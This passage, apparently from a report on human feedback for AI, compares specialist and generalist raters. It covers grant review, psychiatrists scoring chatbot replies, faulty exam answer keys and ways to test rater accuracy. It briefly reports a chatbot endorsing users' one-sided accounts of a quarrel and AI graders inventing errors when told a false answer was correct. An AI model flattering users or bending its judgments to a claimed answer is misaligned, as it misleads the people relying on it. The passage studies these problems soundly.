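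The comparison between researchers and crowdworkers does not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of care. Nakamura and colleagues had predicted that the crowdworkers would do worse because they had less reason to pay attention. The researchers were also not specialists in most of the topics. For two of the studies, scholars with relevant expertise labeled some of the texts, and the researchers showed no systematic sign of disagreeing with these scholars more than with one another. Similarly, English graduates marked most exam tasks about as reliably as teachers did. A careful person with general training in the field may be enough for many classification tasks.

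Nakamura and colleagues labeled whether texts discussed the domestic politics of a foreign adversary. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and relabeled texts they had already seen, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may have contributed, and having written the new rules presumably helped too. Still, the result suggests that even trained raters need the task-specific parts of a guideline.

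### Endorsement that lay raters missed

Generalists can also miss behavior that specialists have learned to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They distinguished between soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation ("reframing") and agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame ("endorsing").

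Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister missed her birthday because the sister has never cared about her. The chatbot could soothe her ("That must have hurt"), reframe the situation by asking whether her sister might have been overwhelmed, or endorse her interpretation ("She has clearly never valued you"). All three replies may sound kind, but the last could make a quarrel worse, and the chatbot has heard only one side.

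Ninety-four American adults rated 90 replies, with about three people rating each one. Two clinically trained raters from a university counseling program independently coded 60 of the replies. Chi and colleagues counted a behavior as present or absent only when both experts agreed, then compared the lay raters' majority judgment with the experts' judgment.

| Behavior | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority said it was absent when it was | Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) |
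| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had noticed (40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 25 to 58 percent). The lay raters had a simplified version of the experts' rubric and knew what to look for, so a lack of instructions does not explain why they missed these instances.

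The experts found endorsement difficult too. Their kappa was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), and the 30 instances exclude every case on which they disagreed. Agreement between the lay raters' average score for endorsement and the experts' average was 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 between the two experts, although averaging several raters tends to raise such figures. The study is therefore good evidence that a single lay rater detects endorsement poorly, but weaker evidence that an expert does much better than a panel of lay raters.

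The lay raters' overall opinions were even less informative about endorsement than their rubric answers. GPT-5.6 wrote some replies as a friend and others as a therapist. Across all of the study's nearly 9,000 replies, it agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist. Yet the lay raters found the two roles about equally helpful, giving the friend an average of 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on these scores would do little to discourage endorsement.

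Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response, so a counselor who marked down every endorsement would sometimes penalize a reply that the user needed. The study did not measure how the replies affected anyone's feelings or behavior, which leaves open whether endorsement should be discouraged. The lay raters were also an imperfect substitute for users, because they read strangers' posts. Someone who had just written about her own sister might have valued agreement more than they did, and been even less likely to notice it.

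## Expert panels in use: grants, clinical ratings and exam answers

Many institutions rely on specialists' judgments because they have no independent standard. Funding agencies ask scientists to score research proposals, AI developers ask psychiatrists to score chatbot replies, and the makers of difficult exams ask academics for the correct answers. Researchers have studied several such panels but have almost never compared them with generalists. These studies therefore show how far specialists' judgments can serve as a standard, but little about whether other people would have judged better.

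### Harsher scores for work close to the evaluator's own

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school had asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10.

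Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjustment for each proposal's and each evaluator's average score. Without the adjustment for evaluators, the gap was 1.10 points. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6, so these gaps were about a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the more distant evaluators are unlikely to have simply received better ones.

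The most novel proposals also scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Nearly all of the drop in scores occurred in the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, slightly more novel proposals tended to score higher.

The figure for novelty is weaker evidence than the figure for closeness. It rests on 689 pairs, and nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as length, but very novel ideas may really be less likely to succeed. The penalty was not significantly larger among evaluators close to the topic. That estimate was imprecise, but it does not support the idea that the nearest specialists are the most hostile to new ideas.

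There are three main explanations for the lower scores from close evaluators:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the scores showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They mark down competitors | A sharp drop for the very closest work, especially if it is also novel | A gradual decline, and no extra drop for close and novel work |
| Distant evaluators know less, so they guess more | More scattered scores from distant evaluators, with the same average | Equally scattered scores, with a different average |
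| Close evaluators notice more flaws | Lower scores as closeness increases | Lower scores as closeness increased |

Boudreau and colleagues favor the third explanation, and it fits best, but the evidence is indirect because they did not count the flaws evaluators noticed. A mild dislike of competitors could also grow gradually with closeness. Since nobody knew how good the proposals really were, the experiment can't show whether the harsher scores were more accurate.

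The choice of evaluators greatly affected the ranking. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores instead of everyone's average, a proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. Two unrelated rankings of that length would differ by 50 places on average. Part of the shift is probably due to chance, because a ranking based on fewer scores per proposal is less stable.

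Like the harsh competition judges, a severe specialist would still make the same choice between two answers in her own field. But if a diabetes specialist also grades answers about skin conditions, where she notices fewer flaws, the developer may conclude that the model is worse at diabetes and spend money on the wrong training data. The evaluators in the experiment were all accomplished medical researchers, averaging 101 publications, so the results do not show how a generalist's scores would compare.

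### Better informed and more biased

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, seem to favor applicants whose work is close to their own. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

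These two effects are hard to separate because both can make a reviewer more likely to fund a good proposal from her own field. Li's method uses the fact that they affect weak proposals differently. Bias helps every applicant in the reviewer's area, whereas knowledge helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Reviewers | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded |
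| --- | --- | --- |
| From another area | 30% | 10% |
| From the same area, with bias only | 35% | 15% |
| From the same area, with better knowledge only | 35% | 5% |
| From the same area, with both | 40% | 10% |

In the last row, the reviewers fund weak proposals exactly as often as outsiders do, so someone who looked only at the weak proposals would miss the bias.

According to an early draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the study covered almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of "permanent" members. Permanent members have similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence on the committee.

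Li measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the proposed topic soon after the review. She could do this for rejected applications too, because applicants had often nearly finished the work when they applied and published it even if the NIH turned them down.

In the draft, each additional permanent member related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as if quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. But Li estimated that excluding the related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

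Citations are a convenient but biased measure of quality. A reviewer who has cited an applicant before may also cite the applicant's next paper, and so may her colleagues. If she seems good at spotting good work, that may partly be because she can predict what her own community will cite.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found the opposite. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the applications as a committee, while the medical school's evaluators did neither. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) help narrow down these reasons in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, which covers 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications by people who knew the applicants' names but did not discuss the applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher gave harsher scores, as in the blinded experiment.

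Hiding names is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The studies also measured different kinds of closeness. Shared keywords and self-rated expertise reflect knowledge of a topic, while a citation may also reflect a professional tie. Knowing the topic may make reviewers harsher and knowing the applicant may make them kinder, although discussion in the NIH committees could also have contributed.

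Some evidence goes against even the first half of that account. *Community review* analyzes grants that an open-science community awarded to its own members. Scores rose slightly with reviewers' self-rated expertise (a correlation of 0.1). But 65 percent of the reviewers were also applicants. They gave other people's projects lower scores and knew less about them, which could produce the same correlation.

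People who rate a chatbot's answers usually have no professional tie to its developers, so the harshness in the medical school experiment is more likely to carry over than the favoritism at the NIH. But a surgeon might still favor an answer that recommends surgery, both because she knows when surgery works and because it is her trade. As at the NIH, replacing her with someone neutral would remove her knowledge along with her bias.

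### Disagreement among hand-picked specialists

Funders often send an application to specialists chosen for its topic instead of a standing panel. If knowledge of the topic brought reviewers closer to a single correct verdict, these specialists should agree with each other more than panel members do. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, registered that prediction before analyzing 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found that the specialists agreed modestly less.

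The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the applications that went to specialists may have been harder to judge. Panel members may also have developed a shared sense of what a typical application looks like, which outside specialists lacked.

Grant reviewers generally disagree a lot. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an early study of the US National Science Foundation in which the ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At that level, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application for the ICC of their average score to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Much more depended on the particular application, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient reviewers would have changed little.

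### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

By contrast, differences between individual psychiatrists who rated AI output were large and stable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric and practicing on examples. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

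| Criterion | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
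| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every ICC in the first column is below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC for most criteria to fair by the same convention.

Four of the alphas are negative, but three are so close to zero that they could easily be due to chance. Only the alpha for boundaries, the rating of how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limitations, is reliably below zero.

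### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pooling all the scores and pairing them at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. An alpha of 0 means two scores for the same item differ as much as two scores picked at random from the pool, and a negative alpha means they differ more.

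This can happen even if the raters never rank items in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their scores for the same reply always differ by two points, so the squared difference is 4. Half the pooled scores are 4s and half are 2s, so two scores drawn at random match half the time, and their average squared difference is 2. Alpha is then 1 − 4/2, or −1.

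The boundaries scores showed a milder version of this pattern. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while psychiatrist A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. The negative alpha thus reflects a consistent gap between their scores more than opposite opinions about which replies were better.

A developer could remove much of that gap by subtracting each psychiatrist's average score, or avoid it by asking for comparisons. Whatever the merits of C's standard, neither step would make C's scores on this criterion very useful for identifying the best reply, because C gave 92 percent of replies the same score.

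### Different standards or unclear instructions

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that their disagreements came from different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. When rating boundaries, C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

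The interviews explain the gap on boundaries well. Jafari and colleagues go further and call it an irreducible conflict of values, which is less convincing. The psychiatrists might never agree on whether a chatbot should always remind people that it is an AI, but a developer can settle the question in the rubric. In the study of political texts, the researchers agreed much more after clarifying their rules. A developer who wants to learn about the conflict instead can keep the raters' scores separate.

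It is also unclear how coherent the three philosophies were. C's scores were the highest for both severity and likelihood of harm. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most potential for harm, which fits C's strictness elsewhere. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, which would mean C saw the least. The interviews came after the ratings, so the reasons the psychiatrists gave may not have been the ones that guided their scoring.

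### More disagreement about dangerous replies

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some risks than others. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores lay from their average. This distance was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that might support self-harm, and 0.461 for those that might punish behavior related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but the distance was slightly larger, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

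The psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every topic, and somewhat more on suicide, where mistakes could be fatal, than on ADHD. That difference was statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Disagreement also depended on the model. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores were further apart for GPT-5 (0.921) than for any other model, so a developer can't assume that a panel's reliability on one model will hold for another.

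Some of this disagreement comes from psychiatry itself. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Those clinicians could examine their patients, while the three psychiatrists saw only one message and a reply. Mental health work thus lacks both conditions for sound intuition, which are a predictable task and prompt feedback.

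No lay people scored the replies, so the study provides no evidence that generalists would have been more reliable or more accurate. It is good evidence that a developer can't treat one psychiatrist's score as the truth, but with three raters it can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree.

### Experts who disagree with their earlier selves

A specialist may also give the same item a different score on another day. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry who had scored AI-written business proposals. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 percent rose and 25 percent fell, each by one point.

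Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores they collected the second time, but there may have been very few, since all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth. No score moved by more than a point, so the experts' overall view of a proposal was fairly stable. A one-point shift would matter most when comparing proposals of similar quality, because it can reverse their order.

Experts' changes to their own scores also limit how closely a model can match an expert. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of making a language model predict each expert's exact scores, and the best method for each expert succeeded 23 to 46 percent of the time. The experts matched their own earlier scores only 37.5 percent of the time. If that figure is typical, a model that seldom predicts an expert's exact score may still match the expert's scores nearly as often as the expert would when scoring the same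 work again.

The experts' accounts of how they judged did not help much. In one method, which used a few examples to adjust the model's internal parameters, adding an expert's written criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Perhaps the experts could not put their real standards into words, or their standards had changed by the time they wrote them down. But the test used a single small model and one way of adjusting it, so the method may have made poor use of the text.

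The study did not include non-experts, whose scores might have changed more. The task was also partly a matter of opinion, since the criteria included innovativeness and competitive advantage. Specialists agree much more when a question has a definite answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators independently check 18 AI solutions to difficult physics problems. Any two annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86 percent of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on exactly where the first error occurred.

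### Wrong answers in the answer key

In subjects with definite answers, developers can have specialists write an answer key once and use a program to check the model's answers against it. This removes day-to-day inconsistency in grading, but any mistake in the key affects every answer checked against it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that subject specialists wrote to test AI models. Several audits have found many faulty questions. FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, estimated in 2025 that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

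They also removed some questions that had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of times the metal would bear a load. The official answer assumed ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would lose the point.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops AI models. Experts checked all 2,500 questions with help from several models. They confirmed 668 in their original form, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

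The three-quarters of questions that were corrected or left unsettled did not necessarily have wrong official answers. A correction might have fixed only ambiguous wording or a formatting mistake, and an unsettled question might be sound. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions had serious faults. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they made up between about a sixth and a third of the exam.

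Even that range is rough, because the auditors used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If an expert wrongly accepted a model's answer, the models' scores would have risen without the answer key becoming more accurate.

### How selection concentrates wrong keys

To find questions that AI could not answer, Humanity's Last Exam tested each submission on several models and rejected those that the models got right. A question with a wrong answer key passes this test easily, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. The specialists who wrote the questions therefore probably make mistakes in less than a sixth of their ordinary work.

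Suppose specialists submit 1,000 exam questions, and 50 of them (5 percent) have wrong answer keys. Suppose also that the models' answers differ from all 50 wrong keys and from 95 (10 percent) of the 950 correct ones. If the exam's makers keep only the questions where the models' answers differ from the key, they keep 145 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. This filtering alone raises the error rate from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

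The better the models, the stronger the effect:

| Sound questions on which the models disagree with the key | Questions kept, out of 1,000 | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 2% | 69 | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the models never repeat a specialist's mistake. If they did so on half of the wrong keys, the figure in the middle row would fall from 34 to 21 percent. Careful review of the selected questions would lower it further, but reviewers who expect the usual 5 percent of errors may check far too little.

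As a model gets better at answering sound questions, its disagreements with the answer key become more likely to come from errors in the key. Developers testing strong models should therefore check the key before marking such an answer wrong.

The same selection can occur in training. Developers often want problems that their model can't yet solve, because it has little to learn from the others. If they find these problems by comparing the model's answers with specialists' answer keys, they will also collect problems whose keys are wrong. Reinforcement learning would then reward the model for reproducing the specialists' mistakes.

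Asking an AI grader to check the reasoning as well as the answer may not solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models sound physics solutions along with a false answer described as known to be correct. The models reported an error in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83 percent of the newly rejected solutions, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. When the researchers gave the models a faulty solution and told them its wrong answer was correct, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer.

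## How to detect that specialists are rating worse

Whether specialists rate worse than generalists depends on the project's field, task and model outputs, so the developer has to test it. The first test directly compares the two groups' accuracy. Four further tests can help explain a gap or find problems that the comparison misses.

### Rate the same items blind

The developer draws a random sample from the project's ordinary work and has specialists and generalists rate every item independently. Raters don't see who or what wrote an answer, how anyone else rated it, or any automatic score. Both groups need the same training in the task and the same time per item.

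The developer then checks the ratings against a standard that came from neither group. Sometimes the standard is a result that arrives later, from running a program or a laboratory test. The developer can also use gold items, for which it already knows the correct judgment, perhaps because it planted an error itself, as the EduPanel researchers did. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) gave ten trained experts and ten crowdworkers a visual and an auditory test with objectively correct answers, and the experts followed the correct signal more closely in both. General tests like these show who rates carefully, but to find out whether lawyers misjudge a chatbot's memos, the developer needs gold items made from such memos.

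The sample has to be larger than many pilot studies. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from an accuracy of p₂, each group needs about this many ratings:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If specialists are right 70 percent of the time and generalists 77 percent, n is about 620. With 100 items, a developer could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

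The formula is meant for independent sets of ratings, but here both groups rate the same items, and some items are hard for everyone. The developer can therefore count only the items that one group got right and the other got wrong. If only the generalists are right on 13.5 percent of items and only the specialists are right on 6.5 percent, the gap is still seven points, but about 320 items are enough to detect it.

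Differences in accuracy between individual raters increase the number of raters needed. If each rater judges 62 items and true accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of six points, the project needs about 22 raters per group instead of ten. With only ten, one or two unusually good raters can create a gap between the groups, and no number of extra items would raise the chance of detecting a real gap to 80 percent.

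Random errors in the answer key also make the gap between two groups of raters look smaller. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 verified pairs of answers to legal questions, and in a double-blind check of 5 percent of them, people agreed about 80 percent of the time. If two equally good checkers err independently, that rate means each is right about 89 percent of the time. If a project's key is wrong at random on 10 percent of items, groups that are right 70 and 77 percent of the time will appear to be right 66 and 71.6 percent of the time. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,070 ratings per group.

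If specialists wrote the answer key, the specialist raters may share its errors. If they choose the wrong keyed answer on every faulty item, their measured accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent while the generalists' stays at about 72, so the test wrongly ranks the specialists higher. The faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam suggest this can happen, which is a reason to rely on planted errors and later outcomes where possible.

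An average can also hide that specialists are better at judging strong answers and worse at judging weak ones, because the two effects may cancel out. The developer can report results separately for strong and weak answers, but each group then needs a full-sized sample.

### Repeat some items

Gold items, which have known correct answers, are expensive to create and don't exist for matters of taste. A cheaper test is to have each rater judge some items twice and compare the answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report this kind of consistency.

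The repeats should come weeks apart and among other items, so that raters don't remember their earlier answers. They should also be chosen at random. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) instead used phrases that happened to recur to measure how consistently one expert analyzed the grammar of medieval Latin documents. It notes that stock phrases are the easiest to treat consistently, so the result is an upper bound for the whole collection.

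A specialist can be consistent in one part of a task and inconsistent in another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places but the labels were different. A developer should therefore measure consistency on the judgment it will use for training.

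The rating format should stay the same too. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students scored each chatbot answer in a pair and, at another time, chose the better of the two. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the choices, so it did not reveal that the formats were producing different labels.

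Self-agreement alone can mislead, because a rater who gives everything a 7 agrees with herself perfectly. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed in 2003, corrects for this by dividing discrimination by inconsistency. Discrimination is the variance between a rater's average scores for different items, multiplied by the number of times she rated each item. Inconsistency is the average variance among her repeated scores for the same item.

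In this invented example, four raters score the same four answers twice on a scale from 1 to 10. Answer 1 is the worst and answer 4 the best.

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 8.67 | 0.50 | 17.3 |
| Erratic | 2, 5 | 5, 4 | 4, 7 | 8, 6 | 4.46 | 2.88 | 1.6 |
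| Nearly constant | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Consistently biased | 8, 7 | 6, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 8.67 | 0.50 | 17.3 |

The index exposes the nearly constant rater, who gave the same score twice to three of the four answers. But the biased rater, who might be a physician who marks down plain language, gets the same index as the accurate rater despite ranking the answers backwards, because the index depends only on how far apart a rater's scores are. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rater can be consistent by labeling everything the same or by applying a rule that is always wrong.

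A high index is therefore necessary for good rating but not sufficient. It also may not rise with experience. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios, and the three groups' indexes did not differ significantly. Perhaps flying adds little to this skill, or the pilots knew more in ways the index doesn't measure.

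A simpler version uses two separate checks. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images are, flagged people whose repeated ratings differed unusually widely and people who gave one score unusually often, and excluded 16 of 145 raters. A fixed cutoff based on the group's average, like this one, finds outliers but would miss a fault that most specialists share.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the data substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once in two collections of human feedback. One person had given the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second collection, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.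 The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

The more consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters in this collection also saw similar prompts instead of identical ones. In 392 of the 673 comparisons, one of the two prompts was more harmful, so a rater counted as inconsistent for scoring them 15 points apart may have drawn a sensible distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models, and they did not compare specialists with generalists.

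They also point out that repeats can't detect a rater who consistently applies a different criterion, such as taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on." To detect this, they suggest interviewing raters or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups. A developer could adjust for specialists' overall harshness, then look for kinds of answers that they still score lower than generalists do. If this happened only with short answers, it would suggest that specialists were applying a different criterion.

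### Change one cue at a time

If the specialists seem to apply a different criterion, an experiment can identify it. The developer makes two versions of an answer that differ only in a feature that should not affect the rating, such as the source label, citation format or house style. Each rater sees one version at random, because someone who saw both might notice the edit.

Suppose lawyers give memos an average of 7.4 when the citations follow the usual legal format and 6.6 when they don't, while generalists give 6.9 and 6.7. The format shifts the lawyers' scores by 0.8 points and the generalists' by 0.2. The difference, 0.6 points, estimates how much more the format influences lawyers than generalists. A group's overall harshness doesn't affect this estimate, because it lowers both of that group's averages equally.

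In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran such an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each physician saw eight X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts created all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system.

The radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought a person had written it (standard error 0.15). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points higher (standard error 0.16), which was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that the specialists were more sensitive to the irrelevant label, because the two shifts differ by only 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, and that difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or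 more.

In the same ratings, the specialists were better at telling good advice from bad. Inaccurate advice lowered the radiologists' ratings by 1.00 point and the other physicians' by 0.40, a difference well beyond chance. So a group can be swayed by a label and still be better at telling them apart. The label did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy. A developer should test the cue's effect on the kind of judgment it plans to use, because an effect on one kind may not carry over to another.

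A cue's effect can also change direction. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI. A result from another project, or from a few years ago, therefore can't replace a new test.

Hiding the source doesn't always work, because raters may guess it. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* could reliably tell the chatbot's unlabeled answers from the physicians'. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed no better than chance, but they rated answers higher when they believed an expert had written them. That belief may have raised the ratings, or the clinicians may have assumed that the answers they liked came from experts. Labeling the answers at random can separate the two explanations, because the label is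 then unrelated to the answer's quality.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) shows how to set up the labels. Readers compared pieces of writing with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In the first version, the labels were "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and the name of a famous novelist, which mixed the effect of the AI label with the effect of fame. Replications with more balanced wording, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored," found a similar bias.

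The developer should also ask raters at the end what the label said. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that labels had little effect on ratings of relationship advice, and 31 percent of its participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task. If the same share of raters never notice a label, a shift of 0.5 points among the others will appear as about 0.35 in the average across all raters.

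Cues within the text are harder to isolate than labels, because editing an answer to change a cue may also change its quality. Research on AI judges offers two methods that would also work with people. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) rewrites pairs of answers as little as possible, so that the worse answer has the more attractive style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people rate whether an edited answer still made the same factual claims and was about as good as the original. They checked 250 pairs for edits to length and 250 for edits to emotional tone.

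When a developer tests specialists for bias, the people who check the edits should not all come from the specialists' own profession. If lawyers think an unusual citation format makes a memo worse, they will say the edit changed its quality, and the developer will discard the item that would have exposed the bias. Before testing jargon, the developer also has to decide whether the answer is for a physician or a patient.

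### Plot confidence against accuracy

The developer can also use the gold items to test raters' confidence with little extra work. After each choice, and before seeing anyone else's opinion, the rater states how likely it is that the choice is correct. The developer groups the ratings by stated confidence and plots the share that are correct in each group against that confidence. Points below the diagonal, where a well-calibrated rater's points would lie, indicate overconfidence.

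These invented results come from 620 ratings by each group, with the same overall accuracy as before, 70 percent for specialists and 77 percent for generalists:

| Stated confidence | Specialists' ratings | Correct | Generalists' ratings | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60 | 58% | 220 | 66% |
| 75% | 140 | 66% | 250 | 78% |
| 95% | 420 | 73% | 150 | 91% |

When the specialists are 95 percent sure, they are right only 73 percent of the time. If the developer sent only the less confident ratings to a second reviewer, 113 of the specialists' mistakes would go unreviewed, compared with 13 of the generalists'.

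Each point on the plot needs many ratings. With 60 ratings, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the top row is weak evidence about the specialists' calibration. The plot also needs to cover different levels of confidence. A rater who says "70 percent" every time and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help the developer choose which ratings to check. The developer should also compare her average confidence when she is right and when she is wrong.

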